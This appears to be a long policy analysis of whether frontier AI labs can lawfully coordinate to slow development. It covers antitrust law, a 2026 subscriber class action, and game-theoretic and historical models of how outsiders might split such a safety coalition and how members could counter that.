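The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and it limits antitrust claims against them to actual damages if the companies notify the government. Holland & Knight considers the act only partial protection for a pacing agreement.

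Companies also lack general guidance on collaborating with competitors. *The "Safety" Cartel*, from the newsletter aicentral, reports that the Biden administration withdrew the federal guidelines in December 2024. The antitrust agencies began asking for views on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July. In June 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated pause that Anthropic was discussing.

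### The waiver request and the class action

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the government could mediate talks between the labs "or at least enable" them, by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, and that he saw no need for a waiver for those talks.

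On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their argument that an agreement to progress more slowly than competition would require reduces the value of their subscriptions. They are asking for an injunction and treble damages (three times the proven loss).

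The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, without internal documents or confidential witnesses. In their account, Amodei's essay was the offer, and the other executives' replies were the acceptance. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they also argue that the waiver request shows the companies knew they were coordinating and knew the legal risk, and that going ahead without a waiver shows intent. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

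The plaintiffs also accept that a company may slow down by itself, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal To Slow AI* (2026), and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. They object to companies acting together, so they have to show that there was an agreement. The public replies of 12 September are weak evidence of one. Musk endorsed an essay, and Altman promised to take embedded evaluators, which does not require competitors to coordinate. The plaintiffs would also have to show how much better their subscriptions would have been without the agreement.

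Parallel statements about pacing are easier to defend in court, but they leave the companies free to change their minds. A written promise to slow down only if the others do would hold the companies together better, but it would also give plaintiffs the agreement they need to prove.

### How officials responded

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), gave the first public sign of the administration's view on 15 September. He said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption set off "all of my alarm bells", and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious". He argued that the new rules would protect incumbents from challengers. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, he also said that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that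 he called this his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

The Justice Department was more open to talks. In April, its acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, had called AI collaboration "certainly something that we monitor", in Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). By September, Stanley Woodward led the antitrust division. He offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. Woodward pointed to a 2014 policy statement in which the two agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust problems.

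Guidance would give companies less protection than an exemption. An agency can say what it intends to prosecute, but it can't create a new exemption from the statute. Customers can still sue, though courts may find the agency's view persuasive. So even a sympathetic administration could do little by itself to stop a case like the subscribers'.

In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had gone on to ask both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, a much larger request than a narrow waiver for conversations.

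### How legal exposure can split the members

Legal risk reduces the value of staying in a commitment. With the earlier invented payoffs, B would have needed $21 billion to leave if its rivals took a fifth of the period to follow. If staying adds $4 billion in expected legal costs that B could avoid by leaving, B would need only $17 billion. Leaving avoids only future liability, because B remains responsible for what it has already done.

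A lawsuit can also set the members against each other. Under federal antitrust law, any defendant found liable may have to pay the whole trebled loss and can't make the others contribute. If one defendant settles, courts generally subtract its payment from the trebled total and hold the remaining defendants liable for the rest. Suppose A, B and C cause their customers a loss of $4 billion, or $12 billion when trebled. If A settles for $1 billion and B for $3 billion, C could owe $8 billion, although an equal share of the original loss was about $1.3 billion. Each defendant therefore has a reason to settle before the others do, much as cartel members race to confess.

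A settling defendant can offer evidence as well as money. The subscribers built their complaint without internal documents, so a company that handed over its messages with rivals could strengthen the case against those rivals. The plaintiffs could also ask the company to renounce coordinated pacing in return for a smaller payment. The smaller payment would be a selective benefit from a private party, and accepting it could end the company's part in the commitment.

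SpaceXAI has tried to separate itself from the other defendants. Koenig (2026) reported on 27 October that the plaintiffs had urged the judge to refuse, and had attacked the company's attempt to invoke arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a claim instead of a court. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November, in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, that the judge had denied the request to separate.

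SpaceXAI had some reason to want distance from the other three companies. The weeks of talks that Lehane confirmed involved OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Musk's public contribution on 12 September was a short endorsement. By seeking a separate case, SpaceXAI was looking for a way out of a shared legal risk that would have left the other three still facing it. This doesn't mean that it has abandoned pacing, since any defendant may prefer to fight alone.

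### Whether safety work needs an exemption

Many antitrust specialists think the companies are asking for an exemption they don't need. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, says legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". Former FTC chair Lina Khan says existing laws cover dangerous or defective products. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that the labs have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

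Others distrust the motive. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules behind a waiver.

Some of the disagreement comes from treating very different activities as "safety cooperation". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several, from joint testing to an agreed pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. Judging mainly from the Mondaq analysis, these activities carry quite different legal risks.

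| Joint activity | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents, vulnerabilities and misuse | Low, because it resembles sharing cyber threat information |
| Testing each other's models | Low if the companies limit what they learn about each other's plans |
| Setting common safety standards | Moderate, because a standard can exclude smaller rivals |
| Agreeing on release dates, training compute or speed | High, because these decisions are part of how the companies compete |

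Kanter's argument is strong for the first two rows. Felstead replies that fear of a lawsuit can deter useful cooperation even when the fear has little legal basis, which supports clearer guidance more than an exemption. For the last row, Kanter says AI firms "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products". Fudenberg and Koh's model gives a reason to doubt this. In the model, both firms would be better off pacing over a range of dangers, but neither will do so alone.

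By mid-November, no court had settled whether a coordinated slowdown was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors that question. In the meantime, the labs can share information about incidents and test each other's models. Reliable protection from their own customers' lawsuits over a shared limit on the pace of development would probably require an act of Congress.

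## Judging whether an offer will be believed

Chips can take months to arrive, and a later government can bring back a rule that the present one has waived. A developer that leaves its coalition for such a benefit gives up its place now for something it may never receive. But if the divider provides the benefit first, the developer can keep it and stay in the coalition.

### Testing an offer

B's reservation price was $21 billion when its rivals took a fifth of the period to follow it out. Suppose a divider offers B $5 billion at once and promises another $40 billion after B has left. B should accept if:

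Paid at once + chance of delivery × promised later ≥ reservation price

With these figures, B should accept only if it thinks there is at least a 40% chance that the divider will deliver, since 5 + 0.4 × 40 = 21. The offer would be worth $45 billion if the divider delivered in full, more than twice B's price of $21 billion, but B should refuse if it thinks the chance of that is one in three. B needs less trust if the divider keeps the total at $45 billion and pays more of it at once.

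| Paid at once ($ billion) | Promised later ($ billion) | Smallest chance of delivery B can accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 47% |
| 5 | 40 | 40% |
| 10 | 35 | 31% |
| 15 | 30 | 20% |
| 21 | 24 | 0% |

B should also allow for delay. Chips that arrive after two years will compete with newer ones, so B might value $40 billion of them at only $30 billion. B would then need a 53% chance of delivery.

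The chance in the formula is B's own estimate, so a divider that intends to keep its promise but has broken others before will still have to offer more up front.

But paying at once puts more of the divider's money at risk. If it hands over $21 billion and B stays, it loses all of it, whereas it would have lost $5 billion with the first offer. Some benefits reduce this risk by themselves, such as extra chips that B could not fully use under a cap on training runs.

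### When the divider gains by delivering

Once B has left, the divider can save $40 billion by breaking its word, so it has a reason to pay only if breaking its word would cost it more than that.

If the divider stops paying, it may lose B again. Suppose it owes B $10 billion at the start of each year for four years, and B's absence from the coalition is worth $15 billion a year to the divider. If B would rejoin A and C as soon as the divider missed a payment, the divider would lose $15 billion to save $10 billion, so it pays. But if the commitment collapsed when B left and nobody can revive it, the divider already has what it wanted and can stop paying. B can therefore rely more on later payments when the break is reversible, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with A and C.

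**Reputation** matters if the divider expects to approach other targets. If it cheats B, C will want all its money up front. Suppose a good reputation saves the divider $8 billion on each later deal. Defaulting on $40 billion would still be profitable unless it expected more than five such deals. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a private divider may not have that many targets left. A government has more to lose because it regularly makes promises to companies and other states. In both cases, reputation deters default only if others find out, and B may keep quiet because complaining would reveal that it had sold its place.

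**Contracts** let B ask a court for what it is owed. A contract that leaves B with enough doesn't have to make default unattractive to the divider. If B is certain the divider will default but thinks there is an 80% chance that a court would then award it the $40 billion, the offer is worth 5 + 32 = 37 to B before legal costs and delay, well above its price. But money is a poor substitute for chips in a shortage, so the award might be worth less to B than the promised delivery.

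**Staged exchange** protects both sides. B could leave in four steps, each of which costs it $5.25 billion, and the divider could pay $6 billion for each. If one of them stops, the other has lost about a quarter of the total at most. Two things can spoil this arrangement:

- B may not be able to leave gradually. If A and C respond as soon as B starts one forbidden training run, B suffers most of the loss at the first step.
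- Whoever moves second in the last exchange has no reason to complete it. If both sides foresee this, they have no future to protect in the exchange before it either, and the reasoning runs back to the beginning. Keeping the last step small helps, as does leaving the end date open.

### What it takes to reverse a benefit

The chance of delivery also depends on who can take the benefit away. In the United States, four common benefits compare as follows.

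| Benefit | Who can reverse it | What reversal takes |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president or a successor | A signature; a court can also block the order |
| Statute | Congress and the president | A new law; a court can also strike the statute down |
| Export licence | The agency that issued it | An administrative decision, or no action at all if the licence expires |
| Installed hardware | Its owner, or the state where it stands | Removing it, seizing it or restricting its use |

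A president can grant relief quickly by **executive order**, but a successor can cancel it quickly too. Suppose an order gives B relief worth $6 billion a year for eight years, or $48 billion in all. In December 2026, President Trump has just over two years left in office. If B is sure of the relief for two years and thinks there is a 50% chance that his successor will keep it for the other six, the order is worth $30 billion to B: $12 billion for the first two years plus an expected $18 billion for the rest. If B is sure that the successor will cancel it, the order is worth only $12 billion, and B should stay in the commitment.

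The National Interest's *Getting Smart About Dividing America's Adversaries* offers some evidence of how often this happens, listing several openings to hostile governments that a later American administration undid. The Obama administration improved relations with Cuba and Iran, and the Trump administration reversed both policies. George W. Bush reached an understanding with Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, whom the Obama administration helped to overthrow in 2011. Relations with Vietnam, however, have kept improving since the Clinton administration normalised them in the 1990s. Tax or licensing relief for a company is a much smaller matter, but a new president can cancel it for similar reasons.

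A **statute** lasts longer, but a president can't guarantee one because Congress has to pass it and may refuse, as the Senate did with the moratorium on state AI laws. B should therefore treat promised statutory relief with suspicion until it becomes law, but can count on it after that.

An **export licence** mostly controls future deliveries. A buyer such as G42, whose approval will lapse unless the government renews it, depends on the divider's continued goodwill. **Installed hardware** is the hardest benefit to take back. B can treat chips it owns and is running as a benefit already received, although they will age and a government may still restrict their use. It can count on rented chips only until the contract ends.

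A benefit that is hard to reverse, such as hardware, reassures B but leaves the divider with no leverage over it. A licence that needs yearly renewal reassures B less, but lets the divider punish B for going back to the coalition. A divider with a good reputation can offer the licence, while one that nobody trusts may have to hand over the hardware.

### Crawford's theory of selective accommodation

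Most of the evidence on whether targets believe such offers comes from military alliances. Crawford (2022), in *The Power to Divide*, examines eight cases of alliance diplomacy around the two World Wars and finds that states trying to divide their opponents do best when they credibly accommodate their enemy's current or likely allies. In this strategy, which he calls selective accommodation, a state makes concessions to one state, or compensates it, to isolate another. Defenders can use it to keep a lesser opponent from joining the main threat, and expanding powers can use it to keep their opponents from uniting.

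Crawford expects rewards to work better than threats, particularly when the divider asks for little or wants the target to go on doing what it already does. A target gives up less, for example, by staying neutral than by changing sides. By the same logic, it should take less to persuade a developer that has not signed a pacing agreement to stay out than to get a signatory to leave.

At a 2022 panel, he added some questions for a would-be divider, which appear in Lee (2022), *Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies*. They ask whether the divider can outbid its adversary on the issue the target cares about most, whether it can deliver the reward by itself, and whether it can do so within a reasonable time. Researchers call this ability reward power. The last two questions correspond to the chance of delivery and the allowance for delay in B's calculation. A divider that needs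 someone else's consent is less likely to deliver, however sincere it is.

The divider most often needs the consent of its own allies, who may regard the target as an enemy or own what the target wants. Their objections make the offer harder to put together, and also less believable, because the target can see that the divider may give in to them. In Crawford's cases the allies were roughly the divider's equals, but The National Interest argues that much weaker allies have had the same effect on the United States. Israel and Saudi Arabia opposed the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and welcomed President Trump's withdrawal from it in 2018.

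A government that offered B special treatment could face the same problem at home. If A and C also supply that government, or have allies in Congress, B has to consider whether the government would keep its offer after A and C complained.

### Spain, Italy and the Soviet Union

Britain's dealings with Spain in 1940–41 are the clearest success. Francisco Franco's government sympathised with the Axis powers and was indebted to them for their help in the Spanish Civil War. With German help, it might also have taken Gibraltar and parts of Morocco. Crawford (2008), in *Wedge Strategy, Balancing, and the Deviant Case of Spain, 1940–41*, argues that Spain would have entered the war without Britain's wedge strategy. Britain and the United States offered food and other economic help to Spain, which the civil war had ruined. In return, they asked it to stay out of the war, which it had not yet joined.

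The form of the help made the offer easy to believe. Spain's imports came largely by sea, where the Royal Navy could let a ship through or stop it. Franco could check that each cargo arrived, and Britain could hold back the next one if he moved towards Germany, so neither side had to trust the other for more than a few shipments.

Germany could offer Spain mostly promises. Someone would have to capture Gibraltar first, and the part of Morocco that Franco wanted belonged to France. If Hitler promised it to Spain, he risked turning the French authorities there against him. Hitler met Franco at Hendaye in October 1940 and left without a date for Spain to enter the war. Franco might have joined if Germany could have offered more, so it is hard to say how much Britain's rewards did to keep Spain out.

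Britain had less success with Italy, one of the two cases in Crawford (2011), *Preventing Enemy Coalitions*. Under an agreement of April 1938, Britain was to recognise Italy's conquest of Ethiopia after Italy had withdrawn troops from Spain. The exchange worked at first. Italy brought some of the troops home that autumn, and Britain recognised the conquest in November. But recognition was a one-time benefit, and once Italy had it, Italy had nothing further to wait for. Italy next demanded French territory, including Tunisia and Corsica, which Britain could not give away and France refused to. Italy allied itself with Germany in May 1939, stayed out of the war at first, and joined in June 1940 when France was close to defeat.

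The other case in Crawford (2011) is Germany's offer to the Soviet Union in August 1939, which kept Stalin from joining Britain and France. Germany could deliver part of the offer at once by giving Stalin a free hand in parts of Eastern Europe, and his troops entered Poland within a month. The other part was only a promise not to attack the Soviet Union for ten years. Germany broke it in less than two, after it had defeated France and no longer needed Soviet neutrality in the west.

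### Izumikawa on coercion

Crawford warns that threats can push a target closer to its allies. The political scientist Yasuhiro Izumikawa points to cases in which threats worked, and argues that threats can divide an alliance just as well as rewards. In his theory, dividers usually prefer rewards. They turn to coercion when the target's close alignment with their main enemy poses a grave danger and they can't offer large enough rewards to split the two.

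His case studies concern American policy towards the alliance between China and the Soviet Union. In 1953 the Eisenhower administration decided to keep its economic embargo on China. China then asked the Soviet Union for more help when Moscow was struggling to meet needs at home. The resulting friction contributed to their later split. The embargo worked by making the alliance more expensive, so its success didn't depend on anyone believing an American promise.

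Most threats depend on a promise, because the target has to believe the pressure will stop if it gives in. Germany failed to make this believable in 1905, when it challenged France's position in Morocco to show that Britain would not come to France's aid. The French prime minister dismissed his foreign minister and offered to negotiate. Germany turned him down and insisted on an international conference, which alarmed Britain. The conference ended in France's favour, and Britain and France drew closer.

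Izumikawa's theory suggests watching for dividers that can give a developer little but take a great deal away. The Pentagon may fit this description in its dispute with Anthropic.

### Six attempts on American alliances

In *Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies*, Wallsh, Taffer and Gorenburg (2022) of CNA, an American non-profit research organisation, compared the two approaches in six recent attempts by China or Russia to weaken a US alliance. All six targeted countries that have a defence treaty with the United States. For each attempt, they set a period, described what the divider did and judged how the target's relations with the United States had changed. They treated subversion, meaning interference in the target's domestic politics, separately.

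| Divider and target | Approach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and Germany, 2014–18 | Reward, then subversion | Failure |
| Russia and Greece, 2018–19 | Subversion | Failure |
| Russia and Turkey, 2016–19 | Reward | Success |
| China and South Korea, 2013–17 | Reward, then coercion | Mixed |
| China and Australia, 2016–21 | Subversion, then coercion | Failure, and a stronger alliance |
| China and the Philippines, 2016–21 | Reward and coercion together | Mixed |

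The one clear success was Russia's sale of the S-400 air defence system to Turkey. Turkey had wanted missile defences from its NATO allies for years. Talks about buying the American Patriot system had dragged on, and in August 2015 the United States announced that it would withdraw its Patriot units from Turkey. The day after the failed coup of July 2016, President Vladimir Putin telephoned President Recep Tayyip Erdogan to condemn it, while Western leaders criticised the arrests that followed. Russia formally offered the S-400 in July 2017, and by December the two countries had signed a $2.5 billion contract for two batteries.

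Turkey had good reasons to believe this offer. The system already existed, Russia could sell it without anyone's permission, and Russia would earn money by delivering it. Turkey also did not have to leave NATO. It still lost a lot by accepting, because the United States expelled it from the F-35 fighter programme, under which it had planned to buy 100 aircraft. The split between Turkey and its allies was limited, since Turkey went on supporting Ukraine and took a leading part in a NATO exercise in 2021.

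Germany stopped believing Russia's offer of restraint in Ukraine during 2014. When the crisis began, Chancellor Angela Merkel wanted a diplomatic settlement and resisted the harder line that the United States favoured. Putin encouraged her by joining several rounds of diplomacy and speaking to her almost daily. But he annexed Crimea in March, and the fighting in eastern Ukraine grew worse. By the summer Merkel had concluded that he was not serious, and she began to organise European opposition. Russia was able to show restraint but unwilling to. Because the benefit was continuing restraint, Merkel could check week by week whether Russia was providing it.

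South Korea had a similar experience with China, which could not or would not restrain North Korea's missile programme. China's early courtship probably helped delay South Korea's decision to accept an American missile defence system, but did not prevent it. In the Philippines, China offered economic rewards while still pressing its claims in the South China Sea, and gained less than it might have.

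Wallsh and colleagues conclude that rewards generally work better than coercion or subversion, and that reward power largely determines the result. Of the three older cases they add, only the American effort to win Egypt from the Soviet Union in the 1970s succeeded. The United States first refused to help Egypt recover the Sinai Peninsula from Israel, but at the end of the 1973 war it pressed Israel to spare a surrounded Egyptian division. It then arranged an Israeli withdrawal in Sinai and gave Egypt financial aid, and Egypt later signed a peace treaty with Israel. Egypt received each benefit before committing itself further. Here, too, an ally held what the target wanted, but the United States had enough influence over Israel to get it.

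These results fit Crawford's theory, though nine cases with two clear successes are a small sample. If Izumikawa is right that dividers use threats mainly on targets they can't satisfy with rewards, threats would fail more often even if they worked as well as rewards on any given target. The study's measure of reward power also uses hindsight, rating Russia's power to reward Germany as low because Putin proved unwilling to settle, which Merkel could not have known at the outset. The study also assumes that China and Russia generally want to weaken US alliances, but Russia made money from selling the S-400 and may not have sold it to divide NATO.

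### When the target takes the benefit and stays

These histories cover broken promises by dividers more than by targets. *Major Power Rivalry and Wedge Strategy of Concessions* (2024) examines the target's side, starting from the problem that no institution enforces bargains between states. A country that accepts aid from its ally's rival may therefore spend it on weapons or pass it on to the ally. The paper argues that, because of this risk, major powers wait until the target's relations with its ally have sharply worsened before offering concessions.

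Data for 1960–2010 support this, showing that major powers gave more aid to a rival's ally when the ally's foreign-policy positions were further from the rival's. The data show when powers try to buy influence but not whether the aid divided any allies. The paper also counts all such aid as at least partly an attempt to divide, though some of it was probably given for other reasons.

The same advice would suit someone trying to split A, B and C. A member that has just quarrelled with the others is less likely to take the chips and stay in the group, and it will probably accept a smaller offer to leave.

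### Where firms differ from states

Courts can enforce a contract between two companies, so a written private offer can deserve more trust than an offer between governments. B could sue a cloud firm that failed to provide promised capacity, and the cloud firm could include a clause that makes B repay the benefit if B hasn't left the joint commitment by a certain date. The states in the cases above could not have gone to court in this way. But the companies may be unwilling to put the offer in writing, since the document would be embarrassing if it leaked, and courts generally refuse to enforce a contract with an illegal purpose.

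Contracts protect B less when the divider is a government. American agencies can usually end a contract for their own convenience, paying for work already done but not for the company's expected profit on the rest. Courts are also reluctant to read a contract as a promise that the government will never change the law. So a government's promise of future relief is closer to a promise between states.

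A divider also has to judge whether B's chief executive can get the company to carry out a deal. The board may refuse, shareholders may sue, and staff may resign and take their knowledge to A or C. Leaders of states face opposition at home as well, but a country's citizens can rarely move to a rival within weeks. Because employees signed the appeal for pacing, a divider has some reason to wait until B publicly withdraws or starts a new training run before giving B the full benefit.

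Threats against a developer are less likely to strengthen its coalition than the record of military alliances suggests. Threatened states usually band together because they fear attack, and Spain, Egypt and the Soviet Union were all bargaining over land or the risk of invasion. Firms have no territory to protect, but a developer under pressure may lose contracts or chips. Its coalition partners are also its competitors, so they could gain customers from its trouble, whereas Australia's allies had no comparable reason to welcome China's pressure on it.

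## Judging whether rivals can match the offer

A divider's offer to B can fail even if it is generous and B believes it, because someone who wants to keep the commitment may make staying worth more to B than leaving. In the first example, the divider's chips made leaving worth $11 billion to B, while staying was worth $10 billion. A counter-offer of just over $1 billion would have kept B in. Whether B gets a counter-offer depends on how much the commitment is worth to those who would make it, whether they can supply the kind of benefit B wants, and whether they or the divider can make the last offer.

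### What the commitment is worth to its backers

In the later example, B's price for leaving was $21 billion when A and C took a fifth of the period to follow. A and C each earn at a rate of $80 billion per period during B's head start and $70 billion afterwards, so each ends up with $72 billion instead of $100 billion. Together they lose $56 billion, so they would gain by paying B any smaller amount to stay. To be certain of getting B, the divider has to offer more than $77 billion, the sum of B's price and A and C's combined loss.

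B's departure reduces the three developers' combined earnings by the same amount, from 300 to 223. If A and C are willing to spend as much as they would lose, the divider has to pay for all the harm the departure causes, not just B's share.

In practice A and C may offer much less. Each would like the other to pay, and neither would spend more than 28 alone. If both refuse to pay, B leaves. If the offer to B is secret, they may also not learn of it until B has accepted. An outside backer, such as a government or a foundation, doesn't have to split the cost with anyone, but the commitment may be worth less to it than to A and C.

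### Why a divider may pay more members than it needs

*Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) studies two rival buyers competing for votes in a legislature. One buyer makes all its offers first, and the other sees them and gets one chance to respond. The same reasoning applies directly to a divider and a backer. The figures used here are invented and are in billions of dollars.

Suppose two of the three developers must stay for the commitment to bind, and a backer will spend up to 40 to save it. If we ignore the developers' own stakes for now, each one goes with whoever pays it more. The divider moves first. Unlike the pivotal offers described earlier, its payments don't depend on how many developers leave.

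- If the divider pays only A and B to leave, C stays. The backer has to win back just one of the other two and can spend its whole 40 on that one. The divider must therefore pay A and B 40 each, a total of 80.
- If the divider pays all three, the backer has to win back two of them with the same 40. The divider now needs to pay only 20 each, a total of 60.

The divider saves 20 by paying for one more departure than it needs, but the three payments have to be equal. If it split the 60 into 30, 20 and 10, the backer could win back the two cheapest developers for about 30 and preserve the commitment.

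A divider that pays every member needs:

Total payment = backer's limit × number of members ÷ number that must stay

With three members and a backer's limit of 40, the total cost is 40 if all three must stay, 60 if two must, and 120 if one is enough. Paying extra members can save much more in a bigger coalition. If four of seven members must stay, buying only four costs 160, while buying all seven costs 70.

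The members' stakes can reverse this result. Suppose each developer loses an amount s by leaving, perhaps because staff resign, whether or not the commitment survives. The divider then has to add s to each payment. Buying two developers costs 80 + 2s and buying three costs 60 + 3s, so buying three is cheaper only if s is below 20.

Groseclose and Snyder conclude that buyers should rarely buy only the minimum number of votes they need. In *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions* (2000), they accept a counterexample to one of their original propositions and fix the proposition by adding an assumption. The example with three developers doesn't rely on that proposition.

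The divider makes no offer if breaking the commitment is worth less than 60 to it, because the backer could defeat any offer the divider would be willing to make. The backer then keeps its 40, so a fund for counter-offers can protect a commitment without being spent, as long as dividers believe the money is there.

### Who moves last

Now suppose the backer has to make its offers first and the divider can respond. If breaking the commitment is worth 50 to the divider, the backer has to make any two departures cost at least 50. The cheapest way is to pay each of the three developers 25 to stay, for a total of 75. The backer will spend only 40, so it offers nothing, and the divider breaks the commitment for a trivial sum.

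| Value of the break to the divider | If the backer moves last | If the divider moves last |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | The commitment survives and nobody pays | The commitment survives and the backer pays 30 |
| 50 | The commitment survives and nobody pays | The commitment collapses at almost no cost to the divider |
| 70 | The commitment collapses and the divider pays 60 | The commitment collapses at almost no cost to the divider |

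When the break is worth between about 27 and 60 to the divider, the order of moves alone decides the outcome.

Fehrler and Schneider (2019), in *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, summarise the arguments about which side would realistically move first. Groseclose and Snyder reasoned that a proposal for change has to beat the status quo, so its supporters move first and the defenders can respond. An existing safety commitment is a status quo, which favours the backer. But Groseclose and Snyder also pointed out that a coalition may have to hold together over several legislative sessions, which gives its opponents repeated chances to attack. A safety commitment has to last for years, so a divider can come back with a new offer. Grossman and Helpman objected to any fixed order, since nothing stops both sides from making offers at the same time. If each side can keep answering the other, moving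 last loses most of its advantage, and the amount each is willing to spend matters more.

A counter-offer comes too late to prevent the harm if B has already taken an irreversible step, such as publicly withdrawing and completing a forbidden training run. A divider therefore has a reason to make an offer that expires within days, particularly if A and C would need weeks to get approval from their boards and lawyers.

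Fehrler and Schneider tested the model with students in Zurich, who played the two buyers while a computer played the members. The clearest evidence for the last-mover advantage comes from a version with seven members who favoured the status quo. Change was worth 300 to one buyer, and preventing it was worth 180 to the other. The buyer seeking change never won when the defender could see its offers and respond, but won 47.5% of rounds when both made their offers at the same time.

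The students also paid extra members roughly when the theory predicts. With three members, the first buyer approached 2.66 on average when buying all three was cheapest, and 2.07 when buying two was cheapest. In theory, it should have won every round in both versions, but it won only 83% and 74%. Many losses came from poorly chosen offers. The model therefore predicts the direction of people's choices better than it predicts who wins, and a real divider may do worse than the model predicts.

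### What a coalition can offer

Most writing on counter-offers is about states and calls these offers benefit sharing. According to the case studies in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), security treaties often give states clear benefits to encourage them to join or remain. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) distinguish three things that leading AI states could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. They suggest making these conditional on joining international safety agreements.

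The judgements below apply that literature to the two benefits a divider is most likely to offer.

| Counter-offer | Can it match preferential compute? | Can it match regulatory relief? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared compute | Yes, if members have chips to spare | Only by compensating for its value | Members with chips, or a state with a public computer |
| Shared revenue | Only if B can buy chips with it | Its money value, but not legal immunity | The members that earn most |
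| Shared safety research | Rarely | Rarely | The labs doing the research, or public funders |
| Market access | Often, if the market is large | Often, if the market is large | Customers and exporters in the member states |
| Concessions to the leader | Rarely | Partly, by loosening the coalition's own rules | The other members, in influence or safety |

#### Shared compute

A and C can respond to an offer of chips by offering B chips of their own. But in the earlier example, a batch was worth only $0.5 billion to B under the cap on training runs, compared with $3 billion outside the commitment. If the divider offers one batch for leaving, A and C have to raise the value of staying by more than $1 billion, so they need to give B more than two batches. In a shortage, they would be taking those chips from their own customers.

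The extra chips would also make B more dangerous if it left later. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing technology can bring a lagging state close enough to the leaders to enter a race it would otherwise have avoided. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, which considers what the US government could offer other states, suggests computing power that can only run existing models, or chips with built-in controls that block training runs above a certain size. It also favours access that the provider can cut off. A coalition can share these benefits more safely, but they don't give B the large training run that the divider is offering.

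#### Shared revenue and research

Rivals could also agree in advance to share the profits of whoever wins, which *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) mentions as a way to make collective action easier. Suppose A, B and C put two-thirds of their earnings into a pool and divide it equally. If B leaves the safety commitment and the others never react, B earns 115 and A and C earn 80 each. After the pool is divided, B has just over 99, less than the 100 it gets by staying.

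This arrangement needs no outside money, but it works only if B has to keep paying into the pool after it leaves. The most successful member would also subsidise the others in ordinary times. Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to pooling profits between rivals, but governments could share tax revenue more easily.

Research is much cheaper to share. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for a joint international AI project, points out that every member can have information because giving it to one more costs little or nothing. But a result that everyone can read gives B no reason to stay. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) recommends publicising safety findings worldwide and licensing commercially valuable innovations to member states at affordable prices, but only the licences would help to keep a member in.

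Some members may also use the research without contributing to it. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) accepts that this will happen and argues that some labs and states should bear the cost anyway. That may be right for safety, but it leaves contributors with less money for counter-offers.

#### Market access

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal for an international organisation that would certify states complying with common AI standards. To be certified, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. If a state abandoned the standards, its developers would therefore lose their customers in every certified state.

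This loss could outweigh a large offer. If B earned $30 billion a year, a quarter of it in certified states abroad, its own government's departure would put $7.5 billion a year at risk. By comparison, a year's use of 100,000 B200 chips costs about $8.3 billion at the autumn 2026 price. The governments in the agreement would not have to pay B anything, but their citizens would lose a supplier and their exporters would lose sales in the state that left.

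The threat is strong only if the certified states make up a large part of the market, so the proposal would work best if the United States and China both adopted it. If the threat takes away customers that B would have had without any agreement, it is closer to coercion than to a selective benefit.

#### Concessions to the leader

The member with the best chance of winning a race has the least reason to accept equal terms. Aarne and Petrie (2025) model this problem for two states or blocs in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. The paper covers a proposed kind of AI chip with a secure processor that can prove what the chip has been used for, or block forbidden uses. In the model, each side values the agreement at 1 and values both losing the race and suffering a catastrophe at 0.

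Value of racing = value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance of winning

In Aarne and Petrie's example, winning is worth 1.5 and an uncontrolled race has a 10% risk of catastrophe. A leader with an 80% chance of winning values the race at 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, slightly more than the agreement, which is worth 1. They suggest that the laggard could offer concessions to bring the leader in, which here would have to be worth at least 0.08.

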